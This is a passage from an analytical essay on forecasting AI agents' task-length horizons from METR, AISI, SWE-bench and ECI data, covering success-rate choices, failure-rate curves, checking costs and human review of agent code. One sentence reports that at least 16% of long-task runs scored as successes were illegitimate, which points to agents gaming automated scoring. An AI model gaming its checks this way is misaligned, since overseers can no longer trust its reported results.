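Part of the shortfall comes from METR's method. A strong model's occasional failures on trivial tasks lengthen its 50% horizon but shorten its 80% horizon. In the sensitivity analysis for METR, Barry counted every task under 15 minutes as a success, which raised Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon from 70 minutes to over two hours. The fitting mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 also shortened 80% horizons, so those published before then are too low.

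Errors in human task times also tend to shorten 80% horizons. Barry's rough adjustment for these errors narrows the gap between Claude Opus 4.6's 50% and 80% horizons from tenfold to sixfold. If every model's curve also has the same slope, the gap is about fivefold, which is in line with the other models but still wider than the 3.1-fold gap under the half-life model.

The choice of success rate also affects which model leads. Of two models released in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon nearly twice as long as Gemini 3.1 Pro's, but a shorter 80% horizon. A company that needed dependable work would have had little reason to see Opus 4.6's record 50% horizon as an advance.

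Over longer periods, the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at nearly the same rate. Kwa and colleagues found doubling times of 207 days at 50% and 204 days at 80%. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, the 50% horizon grew 3.6-fold and the 80% horizon 3.8-fold. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend. If so, requiring a higher success rate delays the forecast date by a fixed number of months but doesn't change how fast horizons grow.

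If the 50% horizon is four to ten times as long as the 80% horizon and both double every 3.6 months, the 80% horizon would reach a work-month between February and July 2028, seven and a half to 12 months after the 50% horizon does. Under the half-life model, it would reach a work-month at the end of 2027.

For the strongest models on TH1.1, the 80% horizon was measured more precisely than the 50% horizon. Because of the ceiling effect, the interval for Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon spans more than a factor of ten, while its 80% interval spans a factor of about six. Claude Mythos Preview shows the same pattern, but the other four models have equal or slightly narrower intervals at 50%. METR's statistical reason for preferring 50% therefore holds only when a suite has plenty of tasks longer than the horizon.

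### Does the failure rate fall as a task goes on?

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew his earlier hypothesis. A new analysis had fitted METR's data with a *Weibull curve*, which allows the failure rate to change during a task:

*success probability = 2^(−(t/h)^k)*

When *k* = 1, this is the half-life model. The failure rate falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1, and rises if *k* is above 1. Every AI model had a *k* significantly below 1, typically about 0.6, while the human baseliners had a *k* of about 0.37. Newer models had longer horizons but roughly the same *k*.

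A lower *k* makes an agent better at tasks beyond its 50% horizon and worse at shorter ones. When *k* is 0.6, an agent has a 20% chance of completing a task four times as long as its 50% horizon, compared with 6% in the half-life model. Its 80% horizon is 6.6 times shorter than its 50% horizon, which is within the range of the measured gaps, and its 99% horizon is almost 1,200 times shorter. An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would reach 99% only on tasks of about 37 seconds. At the current pace, the 99% horizon would reach a given length 37 months after the 50% horizon did, instead of 22 months in the half-life model. A 99% horizon of one work-month would then arrive in mid-2030 rather than spring 2029.

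Forecast dates for 99% success are much less reliable than those for 80%. Ord notes that METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull curve, but the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon a twentieth as long as METR's. He concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain", although much useful work requires that success rate.

The curves also can't show what happens within a task. Imagine that half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half a half-life of 16 hours. The agent's hourly risk of failure stays constant within each kind of task. But it mostly fails the harder tasks early, so the tasks it is still on course to complete are increasingly the easier ones. The average failure rate among these remaining tasks therefore drops from 27% in the first hour to about 5% in the eighth. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his original paper.

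Zhao proved that whenever a model's 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon or less, as it is for all six models in the table, the same METR curve could come from failure rates that fall, stay constant or rise within each task. Testing the model on more tasks would not distinguish between these possibilities.

Zhao therefore used METR's repeated runs. If the failure rate is constant during a task, two runs of a one-hour task should both succeed as often as one run of a two-hour task, even when some tasks are harder than others. The single task with the same success rate as the two runs is longer than two hours if the failure rate falls during a task, and shorter if it rises.

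None of the models showed a falling failure rate by this test. The results suggested a rising rate for the five strongest models on TH1. On TH1.1, they suggested a rising rate for nine of the ten strongest models when Zhao used all the tasks, but for none of the ten when Zhao used only tasks with properly timed baselines. Zhao had to assume that runs of the same task are independent and that long tasks are no more varied in difficulty than short ones.

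Even a genuine result would have two possible explanations. Agents may get worse as they work, perhaps because their errors accumulate. Or agents may not get worse, but the difficulty of tasks for AI may increase faster than the time they take people. Zhao argues that only experiments with the same task at several lengths can distinguish between these explanations.

The dispute over why agents fail matters less for a forecast than for finding a remedy. A manager who gives an agent varied tasks cares how many it completes, and the average curve describes this whatever the cause of the failures. If agents degrade as they work, restarting them or clearing their records might help, but neither would help with a task that is too hard from the beginning.

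### From step accuracy to task length

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, ran experiments of the kind Zhao recommends. They start from a general form of the earlier calculation in which an agent with 99% accuracy per step had a 50% chance of completing 69 steps. For any accuracy per step *p* and required success rate *s*, the number of steps is:

*length = ln(s) / ln(p)*

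| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6.6 | 2.1 | fewer than 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

This is the half-life model counted in steps instead of minutes, so each row has the same ratios between its columns. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point to a model's score on a test of single steps, so progress on that test appears to have almost stopped, which is the illusion in the paper's title. But the same improvement lets the model complete tasks ten times as long.

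The researchers then tested whether accuracy stays constant. They gave language models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with numbers. At every turn, the model received one or more words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. The model needed no outside knowledge or plan of its own, so a wrong total meant it had failed to carry out simple instructions.

Larger models kept the total correct for many more turns than smaller models, even when the smaller models were almost perfect on the first turn. But accuracy per step fell as the task went on, which the formula does not account for.

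To find out why, the researchers wrote artificial records of the earlier turns and varied how many of the totals in them were wrong. Models made more mistakes when the record contained more errors, an effect the researchers call *self-conditioning*. This effect is separate from the difficulty of handling a long text, since the records differed only in how many errors they contained. A plausible reason is that language models learn to continue text the way it began, so a record full of mistakes makes another mistake more likely.

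Larger models still showed the effect, but letting models reason in writing before each answer largely removed it. Reasoning models could also carry out far more steps in a single turn, and GPT-5 completed over 1,000.

Self-conditioning is therefore an unlikely explanation for the rising failure rates in Zhao's analysis, because the strongest models there include o3 and GPT-5, both of which reason before answering. Keeping a running total is also far simpler than software work, and it has no tests that could reveal an error and prompt a repair. A software agent that checks its work can complete many more steps than the formula predicts. It may also fail even if it carries out each step accurately, because it chose the wrong design at the start.

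### When 50% is enough

A 50% success rate can be worth having if someone can cheaply tell good work from bad. Suppose a job costs *H* when a person does it, an agent's attempt costs *a*, and checking the result costs *v*. The agent tries once, and if the check finds a failure, a person does the whole job. With a success rate of *p*, the average cost is *a* + *v* + (1 − *p*)*H*. This is less than *H* whenever:

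*a + v < p × H*

For a month-long project at 50% success, using the agent saves money as long as the attempt and the check together cost less than paying a person for about 83 hours. If they cost ten hours' pay, the agent saves an average of 73 hours' pay per project at 50% success and 124 at 80%, so it is already useful at 50%. The calculation doesn't assume that the agent retries failed projects, so it holds even if the agent always fails the same ones.

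The argument for more retries is weaker. *agent economics a botec on feasibility*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, uses the half-life model to argue that an agent's cost per success grows exponentially with task length, while a person's cost grows linearly. An agent needs two attempts on average for a task as long as its horizon (*t* = *h*), and 16 for a task four times as long (*t* = 4*h*). If each attempt costs a tenth as much as a person, the agent is cheaper only for tasks up to 3.3 times its horizon. Cutting the cost of an attempt by another factor of ten only doubles that limit, so longer horizons matter much more than lower prices.

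The exact limit is doubtful, because agents do better on very long tasks than the half-life model predicts. However, the calculation assumes that attempts are independent and leaves out the cost of checking them. If an agent always fails a task, further attempts add cost without producing a success.

Imperfect checks are a more serious problem. If an agent succeeds half the time and the checker passes one in ten of its failures, about 91% of the accepted work is correct. Reaching 99% requires a checker that passes only one failure in 100. Metavert reports that in METR's review of TH1.1 tasks longer than eight hours, at least 16% of the runs scored as successes were illegitimate. A company that relied on scoring programs like these would accept a good deal of bad work, and careful human review of a month-long project could take much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

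When nobody can check the work before it takes effect, whether an attempt is worthwhile depends on the agent's own success rate, *p*. If success gains *B* and failure loses *L*, an attempt is worth making only when *p* is greater than *L*/(*L* + *B*). This threshold is 50% when the loss equals the gain, 80% when the loss is four times the gain, and 99% when it is 99 times the gain.

If an agent writes a bad internal tool, it does little harm because staff can try the tool and discard it. The mid-2027 date for 50% success is a reasonable guide for that kind of work, provided the tests are good. But an agent that moves a bank's live records to a new database can permanently destroy data. The bank would need either a rehearsal on copied data and a way to undo the change, or a success rate so high that METR's measurements can't be used to estimate when agents will reach it.

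## Does the trend look the same on other coding datasets and in other domains?

Growth rates vary less across datasets than the horizons themselves do. On most of the datasets researchers have checked, horizons double every two to eight months, with four to five months the most common estimate. But in mid-2025, the best models had horizons of an hour or more in some fields and about two minutes in others.

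### Computing a horizon on someone else's benchmark

METR built its task suites to measure time horizons, but most other benchmarks record only whether a model solved each problem. To calculate a time horizon from those results, a researcher also needs to know how long each problem takes a person. Some benchmark builders timed people or asked experts to estimate, and otherwise the researcher has to make the estimates. The researcher then fits the curve the same way as for METR's tasks.

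Companies often publish only a model's average score, without saying which problems it solved. A researcher can then assume a slope for the curve and find the horizon at which the predicted average matches the published one. For the four task lengths in the earlier worked example, which range from 15 minutes to 16 hours, an average score of 54% implies a horizon of about two and a half hours whether the slope is 0.65 or 1.3. An average of 5% implies two minutes with the flatter curve and seven minutes with the steeper one. This method is therefore reasonable for middling scores and poor for very low or very high ones, which are common when a benchmark is new or nearly saturated.

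It also fails when all the tasks are about the same length. METR rates all seven RE-Bench tasks at eight hours. Kwa and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in 4% of its attempts at these machine learning research problems and o3 in 40%. With a slope of 0.65, those scores imply horizons of 16 minutes and just over five hours. The two models came out less than two months apart, and on the full suite o3's horizon was only about twice as long. Because the RE-Bench tasks all have the same rated length, the horizon estimates depend mostly on the assumed slope.

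### SWE-bench Verified

The 2025 METR paper includes one test on a coding dataset that METR did not build. SWE-bench Verified consists of real issues from large open-source projects, such as the plotting library matplotlib and the web framework Django. Its builders kept only issues with a clear description and a solution that a program can check. (Whether the projects' maintainers would accept a solution that passes is a separate question.)

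The human times come from annotators, who estimated how long each issue would take to fix for an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code. They chose from four ranges: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, or more than four hours. Kwa and colleagues converted each range to the geometric mean of its ends, so an issue in the one-to-four-hour range counts as two hours. They then fitted curves to the published results of six models, treating issues from the same project as a task family.

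The horizon doubled about every 70 days. On METR's own tasks, the figure for models released in 2024 was 143 days.

| Model | Horizon on METR's tasks | Horizon on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.4 minutes | 0.8 minutes |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.6 minutes | 1.2 minutes |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (first version) | 18 minutes | 5.9 minutes |
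| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (second version) | 29 minutes | 17 minutes |
| o1 | 39 minutes | 51 minutes |

The weakest models have much shorter horizons on SWE-bench Verified, while o1's is slightly longer. Kwa and colleagues suspected that the time labels were inaccurate, so they paid baseliners to attempt six of the issues. Four were labeled as taking under 15 minutes, which the analysis counts as 3.9 minutes. These took the baseliners 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, with a geometric mean of 33. The two issues labeled as taking one to four hours took between two and three hours, close to their label.

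A likely reason is that someone new to a project has to learn the code before changing anything, which lengthens a five-minute fix proportionally much more than a three-hour one. Time labels that assume familiarity with the code are therefore too short for the easy issues, which shortens the estimated horizons of weak models and exaggerates later growth.

The bias is large enough to explain most of the difference. From Claude 3 Opus to o1, the horizon doubled 5.9 times on SWE-bench Verified and 2.6 times on METR's tasks. If the easy issues really take 33 minutes instead of 3.9, that error alone could account for up to 3.1 of the 3.3 extra doublings. Four issues are a very small sample, and nobody timed issues in the range from 15 minutes to an hour, where o1's horizon lies. Still, the 70-day figure is weak evidence that agents were improving faster on real repositories than on METR's tasks,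 though it is better evidence that they were not improving more slowly.

### Nine benchmarks, from coding to driving

In July 2025, METR repeated the analysis on nine existing benchmarks. The coding benchmarks were SWE-bench Verified again and LiveCodeBench, which collects problems from programming contests. The others cover mathematics, science questions, computer use, video, robotics and driving. METR reports similar exponential trends at different absolute levels.

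Time horizons differed by more than a hundredfold across benchmarks. They were around an hour or longer on many of the reasoning and coding benchmarks, but about two minutes on computer use, where the model operates ordinary programs by looking at the screen and clicking. The median doubling time was about four months, and the range was 2.5 to 17 months.

The two-minute figure is easy to reconstruct from results on OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks. People take a median of about 112 seconds per task and complete roughly 73% of the tasks. The best systems in spring 2025 scored a little over 40%. A model that completes slightly fewer than half of a set of two-minute tasks has a horizon of a little under two minutes.

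This low figure matters for software too, because a programmer building an app has to open it, click through it and notice that a button is in the wrong place. None of the tasks in METR's first suite requires a mouse. The computer-use horizon was two minutes in July 2025 and would need 12.3 doublings to reach 167 hours. At the median rate of one doubling every four months, it would get there in August 2029, about two years after METR's trend. At 17 months per doubling, it would take more than 17 years. An agent can avoid some of this work by testing a program through typed commands, so the computer-use horizon isn't a strict limit on software projects. But it does suggest that projects with a lot of visual work will be automated later than the headline date.

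### Cybersecurity

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes its own time horizons for cybersecurity tasks in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. In each task, a model must find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system, for example by working out what a compiled program does or by breaking into a website. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It reports 80% horizons, with 2.5 million tokens allowed per attempt. On this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes, not far from the 80% horizon of 25 minutes on METR's tasks for GPT-5, which was released the month before.

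In November 2025, AISI estimated that the cyber horizon doubled every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, measured from the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024. When AISI applied the same start date and success rate to METR's data, it got a doubling time of 4.2 months.

AISI checked whether any one model was responsible for the 4.7-month result by leaving out each in turn. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so no single model in the data changes it much. This check tells us less about how new models will affect the estimate, which had nearly halved in three months before Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both scored well above the trend. AISI does not know whether they mark a faster pace or a one-off jump.

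AISI's tasks can no longer settle the question. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and the sixth too once AISI removed the token limit. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon. The limit keeps the models comparable, but AISI has found that recent models gain more than older ones from extra tokens, so the limit probably hides some of the growth in horizons as well as shortening them.

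Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion about Mythos Preview from different data. It combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can build working exploits, into a single score. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. The score isn't based on human completion times, so it can't be used to confirm AISI's time horizons, but it makes it unlikely that the jump came from a quirk in AISI's tasks.

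### Machine learning research

WeirdML is a benchmark in which models write code to solve unusual machine learning problems. Horizons calculated from it double about every five months, close to the recent pace on METR's tasks, but in early 2026 they were almost four times as long as METR's. Machine learning is a large part of what AI companies' engineers do, so a fourfold difference in either direction matters to the forecast. If horizons double every 3.6 months, that difference shifts the forecast by about seven months.

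### Estimating horizons METR has not measured

Forecasters fill the gaps in METR's measurements with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which is a little like an IQ score. Epoch AI infers each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability from overlapping benchmark results. It sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and requires at least four benchmark results per model.

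To convert the index, a forecaster takes the models that have both an ECI score and a METR horizon and fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon. When Epoch launched the index, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling:

*log₂ h = log₂ h₀ + (ECI − ECI₀) / 5*

Here *h₀* and *ECI₀* are the horizon and ECI score of a model that METR has measured. Using GPT-5, which has a score of 150 and an original horizon of 137 minutes, the formula gives a horizon of 91 minutes for o3, which Epoch AI scores at 147.1. METR's original measurement for o3 was 94 minutes. For o1, which scores 142.7, the formula gives 50 minutes, compared with a measured 39.

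The same rule of five ECI points per doubling converts ECI growth rates into doubling times. Since September 2024 the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year, equivalent to a doubling every 4.3 months. Non-reasoning models gained only six points a year, equivalent to a doubling every ten months. The 4.3-month figure agrees well with METR's recent trend, but it is only partly independent support because the five-point rule itself comes from METR's horizons.

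The number of ECI points per doubling of METR's horizon may also vary. Epoch AI estimates that growth in the best ECI score sped up by 90% in April 2024, while growth in METR's horizon sped up by only 40%, in October 2024. If five points always corresponded to one doubling, both would have sped up at the same time and by the same proportion. Noise could account for some of the mismatch, since both estimates are based on few models. A varying rate would also fit Nguyen and Fithian's finding that some doublings of the horizon take less added ability than others.

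#### How the predictions turned out

In December 2025, Epoch used ECI to predict the horizons of three new models, as Aigazine reported. METR later measured all three:

| Model | Predicted from ECI | Measured on TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4.9 hours | 3.7 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 hours | 5.9 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.6 hours | 4.9 hours |

The model with the longest predicted horizon had the shortest measured one. METR changed its task suite between the prediction and the measurement, which may explain part of the error, though Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was almost the same on both suites. ECI could account for 92% of the variation in METR's results and still miss single models by a factor of two, because those results span many doublings. The geometric mean of the three predictions was only 25% too low, so ECI seems to be a better guide to where the frontier is than to which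 company is ahead.

One cause of such errors is that ECI covers much more than software. Epoch also publishes scores for separate fields, and gives the example of a model with a general score of 155 that performs in mathematics like a model with a general score of 160. Those five points would double its implied horizon without making it better at fixing bugs. Companies can also train their models to do well on particular benchmarks. Epoch tries to limit the effect of this by running its own tests and collecting results from independent leaderboards.

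Anthropic now publishes its own version of the index, which adds internal benchmarks. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* read the scores off a chart and found that they accounted for more than 99% of the variation in METR's 50% horizons. It predicted horizons of 18.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.7 and 40.3 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8, it calculated the scores from 11 evaluations instead of 25. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, by the same analyst, repeated the fit with the new scores. The predictions for the same two models fell by 16–18%, to 15.4 and 33.8 hours, entirely because of the change in benchmarks.

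The analyst predicted an 80% horizon of 5.5 hours for Mythos Preview, but METR measured 3.1 hours. The figures may differ because METR tested an early version from February or March, whereas Anthropic's score was for the version it launched in April. AISI found the later version substantially stronger on cyber tasks, and it seems plausible that it was also stronger on software tasks. The predicted 50% horizon was too long for TH1.1 to measure.

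### Level, growth and the forecast

| Dataset | Source of human times | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| METR's TH1, 2024 models | Mostly timed attempts | 4.7 months |
| SWE-bench Verified, six models | Annotators' ranges | 2.3 months |
| METR's nine benchmarks, July 2025 | Varies | Median 4 months (2.5–17) |
| WeirdML | Estimates | 5 months |
| AISI cyber tasks, November 2025 estimate | Over a third timed | 8 months |
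| AISI cyber tasks, February 2026 estimate | Over a third timed | 4.7 months |
| ECI since September 2024, converted | None of its own | 4.3 months |

Apart from the slowest of METR's nine benchmarks, these doubling times lie within a factor of four of one another. The shortest, from SWE-bench, depends on biased labels, and AISI replaced the longest, eight months, once it had newer models. The horizons themselves differ by a factor of more than a hundred. One would expect similar doubling times but different horizons if general improvements in the models help in every field, while the starting horizon depends on how well the field suits the models and on who timed the tasks.

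The agreement among the seven rows is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them cover the same few companies' models over much the same period. A burst of progress at those companies therefore shows up in all of those rows. Like METR's own tasks, the datasets also leave out work that is hard to score.

For software in general, the forecast should therefore keep METR's growth rate, with a wider margin, and treat the 40-hour starting point as specific to METR's tasks. The largest gap between METR's tasks and another coding dataset was almost eightfold, for Claude 3 Opus on SWE-bench Verified. If some other kind of software work is that much harder for agents, its horizon in November 2026 would be five hours instead of 40, and would need five doublings to reach a work-month. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would happen in the spring of 2028, almost a year after the horizon on METR's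 tasks reaches the same length. At AISI's older rate of eight months per doubling, it would happen in the spring of 2030.

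## Does the trend hold on messy tasks and under human review?

Agents succeed less often on messy tasks than on tidy ones, and human reviewers reject much of the code that passes automatic tests. When project maintainers judged agents' solutions to real software issues, the best agent's 50% horizon was about one-seventh as long as the tests implied. If horizons keep doubling at the latest rate, a gap of that size delays the forecast date for automating month-long projects by ten months. It is less clear whether the gap stays the same as models improve. Until 2025, success on messier tasks rose about as fast as on tidier ones, but even the messiest of those tasks were less messy than writing a good research paper.

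### What tidy tasks leave out

An engineer with a month-long project has to find out what the users want, agree on a design with colleagues and guess which shortcuts will cause trouble later, but METR's early tasks involve very little of this. Kwa and colleagues note that a program scores every task in TH1, which restricts what a solution can look like and leaves less room for judgment. No task involves working with or against other agents. Few tasks involve a limited resource or carry a penalty for a single mistake, and the environment usually stays the same unless the agent changes it.

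These omissions matter because many people read METR's graph as a forecast about jobs. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, people who share the graph online often imply that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers.

Agents' failures in early 2025 suggested that they handled the missing features badly. Two of the tasks that were hardest for their length required the agent to work out a hidden mathematical function without being able to test guesses freely. Without easy feedback, agents often couldn't tell whether their answer was right. They also rarely looked for information before they needed it. In one task, the instructions mentioned a file that explained how to use an unfamiliar programming interface. Agents typically guessed at the commands and opened the file only after an error.

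### The messiness score

To measure the effect of messiness, Kwa and colleagues wrote 16 yes-or-no questions about features that make real work harder than a benchmark. Two contractors and a researcher answered them for the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, and each "yes" added one point to a task's *messiness score*.

Some of the questions concern feedback. A task gets a point if the agent has no ready-made way to check its answer as it works, and another if the agent can't easily tell which effects it caused, as when speeding up a computer network that also slows down at random. Other questions concern risk, such as whether a weaker professional would have at least a one-in-five chance of making an irreversible mistake in the first half of the work. A task also gets a point if a solution could meet the stated conditions and still be useless, such as a small language model that reaches the required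 accuracy but takes a minute to produce each word.

The average task scored 3.2 out of 16, and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

Each extra point of messiness lowered the average success rate by about eight percentage points from what task length alone predicted. For an agent with the success curve from the earlier worked example, that is like making a task near its 50% horizon 1.4 times as long. If every point has the same effect on the odds of success, the horizon on tasks with a messiness score of 8 is about five times shorter than on average tasks. At the latest doubling time, agents would reach a given horizon on those tasks nearly nine months later than on average tasks. Extending the calculation to a research paper gives a horizon eight to 60 times shorter, but that goes well beyond the tasks METR measured.

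The discount could be too large. The researchers chose features they expected to be hard for the models of the time, so the score probably exaggerates how much messiness in general hurts agents' performance. They also warn that the score may work less well for much later models. Messiness explained only about a quarter of the variation in success that task length left unexplained.

Making a task messier for people can even help an agent. Kwa and colleagues took a task of finding a fact in a collection of documents, replaced the file names with meaningless ones and removed the name of the relevant report from the instructions. The time people needed rose from 24 minutes to 53, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for the report's name exactly as the instructions gave it, found nothing because the file used a slightly different name, and guessed.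 Without a name to search for, it looked more widely.

#### Did messy tasks improve more slowly?

Kwa and colleagues split the tasks into a cleaner and a messier group. On tasks that take people less than an hour, AI success rates rose by 40 percentage points in both groups between January 2023 and May 2025. Success rates were lower on the messier tasks throughout, but showed no sign of levelling off.

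This is the best early evidence that messiness imposes a roughly constant penalty. However, the messier group was messy only compared with other benchmark tasks. The comparison shows that a few added complications didn't slow progress, but not whether ten at once would. Messy tasks also tended to be long, so few short tasks had high messiness scores.

### A newcomer's hours

Outside contractors took five to 18 times as long as maintainers in METR's test on its own code, which used work that nobody had designed as a benchmark. Kwa and colleagues took five recent issues and split one into two because it described unrelated jobs. They did not require results that a program could check. Maintainers graded the solutions as they would a colleague's, giving full marks to code they could accept unchanged and a quarter of the marks to code that needed minor changes.

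GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 attempted all six jobs several times. Three of the jobs had taken a maintainer five minutes each. The agent built on o1 averaged more than 0.8 on two of them but scored zero on the third, which required short comments in ten files. A contractor had needed 93 minutes for that job, and none of the three models completed it in about 30 attempts. The agents also made no progress on two jobs that had taken a maintainer 20 minutes. Since o1's horizon on METR's tasks was 39 minutes, a forecaster using the maintainers' times would have expected far more successes than one using the contractors' times.

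Time horizons therefore measure how long tasks take someone new to the codebase. A maintainer remembers earlier bugs, knows where to look and can tell whether the organisation would prefer a quick patch or a thorough repair. Contractors and agents start with none of this knowledge, but lacking it affected them differently. Contractors often had to look up the tools and statistical methods the code used, while agents knew the tools but struggled with the amount of surrounding code they had to take into account.

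If insiders were five to 18 times faster on large projects too, a 40-hour horizon would cover only about two to eight hours of an insider's work. Projects that take an insider a month would then arrive eight to 15 months later than the headline date. But the ratio probably shrinks as projects get longer:

| Job | Maintainer | Contractor | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a missing folder | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 76 minutes |
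| Change a statistical method | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 93 minutes |
| Half of the split issue | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 64 minutes |
| Comment ten files | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 88 minutes |

The contractors needed between one and one and a half extra hours whether the job took a maintainer five minutes or 20. If that was one-off time spent learning the code, it would hardly matter in a 167-hour project. The two longer SWE-bench issues that METR timed fit this explanation, since newcomers took about as long as the labels give for people familiar with the code. But a large project has more code to learn. The true discount for a month-long project is probably well below fivefold, but we can't be sure from four pairs of times, one of which includes a contractor's solution that was not good enough to accept.

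Maintainers took an average of three and a half minutes to review each solution. If a repair that a maintainer could make in five minutes took that long to review, the agent would have to succeed more than 70% of the time to save the maintainer any work. Review takes a smaller share of the time on longer jobs if reviewers can judge the result without redoing much of the work.

### What reviewers think of code that passes the tests

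METR (2026) has compared automatic tests with human review in two studies. In August 2025, its staff reviewed some of the solutions that an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced for 18 tasks from large open-source projects. The human solutions to these tasks averaged more than 500 lines of code. Staff reviewed four of the agent's solutions that had passed the tests and found none acceptable.

Four solutions are too few to estimate how much to shorten the horizon. Even if reviewers would accept half of such solutions overall, they would reject all four in a random sample about 6% of the time. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the code. A success rate of zero also doesn't give a 50% horizon, because there is no task length at which the agent succeeds half the time.

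#### The maintainers' verdict

METR's second study, published in March 2026, used SWE-bench Verified. Four people who maintain scikit-learn (a machine learning library), Sphinx (a documentation tool) or pytest (a testing tool) reviewed 296 AI-written *pull requests*. A pull request is a proposed change that maintainers must approve before it joins a project's main code. The requests covered 95 issues and came from five models, from the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

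The maintainers didn't know who or what had written each change. They decided whether to accept it, gave reasons for any rejection and rated how close it was to being acceptable. METR asked them to ignore missing tests, which made the standard easier for agents to meet. METR counted almost every solution that failed SWE-bench's automatic tests as a rejection, without asking for a review. Spot checks suggested this was fair, since the tests had failed a valid solution on only one of 27 issues.

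Reviewers don't always agree with each other, so METR also mixed in 47 of the original human-written changes, all of which the projects had accepted at the time. The maintainers accepted 68% of these changes. METR counted that rate as a score of 100%, so a model whose solutions the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would score 50%.

Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI solutions that passed the tests. The models' average score was 24 percentage points lower under human review than under the tests. Lowering the standard to "at least 80% of the way to an acceptable change" made little difference.

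Some rejected solutions broke other code or didn't fix the problem, while others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Claude Opus 4's solutions were acceptable barely more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but it produced working, poorly written code for many issues on which the older model had failed the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly in code quality. GPT-5's code passed the tests about as often as that of Anthropic's models, but its quality was much worse.

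#### From acceptance rates to horizons

METR also fitted success curves to both sets of results:

| Model | Horizon by tests | Horizon by human review | Discount | Delay at 3.6 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (first version) | 4 minutes | 2 minutes | 2× | 4 months |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes | 5× | 9 months |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes | 9× | 11 months |
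| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes | 20× | 15 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes | about 7× | 10 months |

These horizon estimates are rough because the SWE-bench issues cover a narrow range of human completion times. METR is confident that scoring by tests overstates the horizon by a large factor, but puts little weight on the exact values.

It may seem odd that rejecting half of the passing solutions shortens the horizon by much more than half. Success curves are fairly flat, so an agent has to attempt much shorter tasks to raise its success rate substantially. If reviewers accept a fixed share *a* of the solutions that pass, the agent reaches 50% under review only on tasks where:

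*pass rate = 0.5 / a*

When reviewers accept 60%, for example, the agent must pass the tests 83% of the time. The next table gives the resulting discount for an agent with the slope of 0.65 from the earlier worked example.

| Share of passing solutions accepted | Pass rate needed | Horizon is shorter by | Delay at 3.6 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 56% | 1.3× | 1 month |
| 75% | 67% | 2.1× | 4 months |
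| 60% | 83% | 5.6× | 9 months |
| 55% | 91% | 12× | 13 months |
| 50% or less | 100% or more | No 50% horizon | – |

A small change in how often reviewers approve the code can therefore change the horizon greatly, which helps explain why GPT-5's discount is so much larger than Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Better code quality could also lengthen the horizon under review quickly. Raising acceptance from 55% to 75% would remove nine months of delay even if the agent passed no more tests.

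The agents in METR's study had a single attempt, while human contributors usually revise their work in response to comments. METR thinks better instructions would fix many of the complaints about style and project conventions, so it does not treat the gap as a fundamental limit on the models' abilities. A sevenfold discount is a reasonable estimate for an agent that works alone and submits once. The discount should be smaller for an agent that can respond to a reviewer, but someone has to spend time on the review.

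However, the human-written changes in this study averaged only 17 lines. Those in the August 2025 tasks were about 30 times larger, and reviewers accepted none of the four solutions they saw. The studies used different reviewers and models, so this is only weak evidence that acceptance falls as changes get bigger. If it does, the sevenfold discount is too small for a month-long project.

Newer models also struggle with strict human standards. Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026) describes a benchmark from the AI company Cognition that uses scoring criteria from senior open-source maintainers. The best model in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8, met their standard on only 13.4% of the hardest tasks. Because those tasks were chosen for their difficulty, this doesn't show how much of the shortfall comes from the stricter standard. Measuring that would require results from ordinary tests on the same tasks.

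### Work that needs judgment

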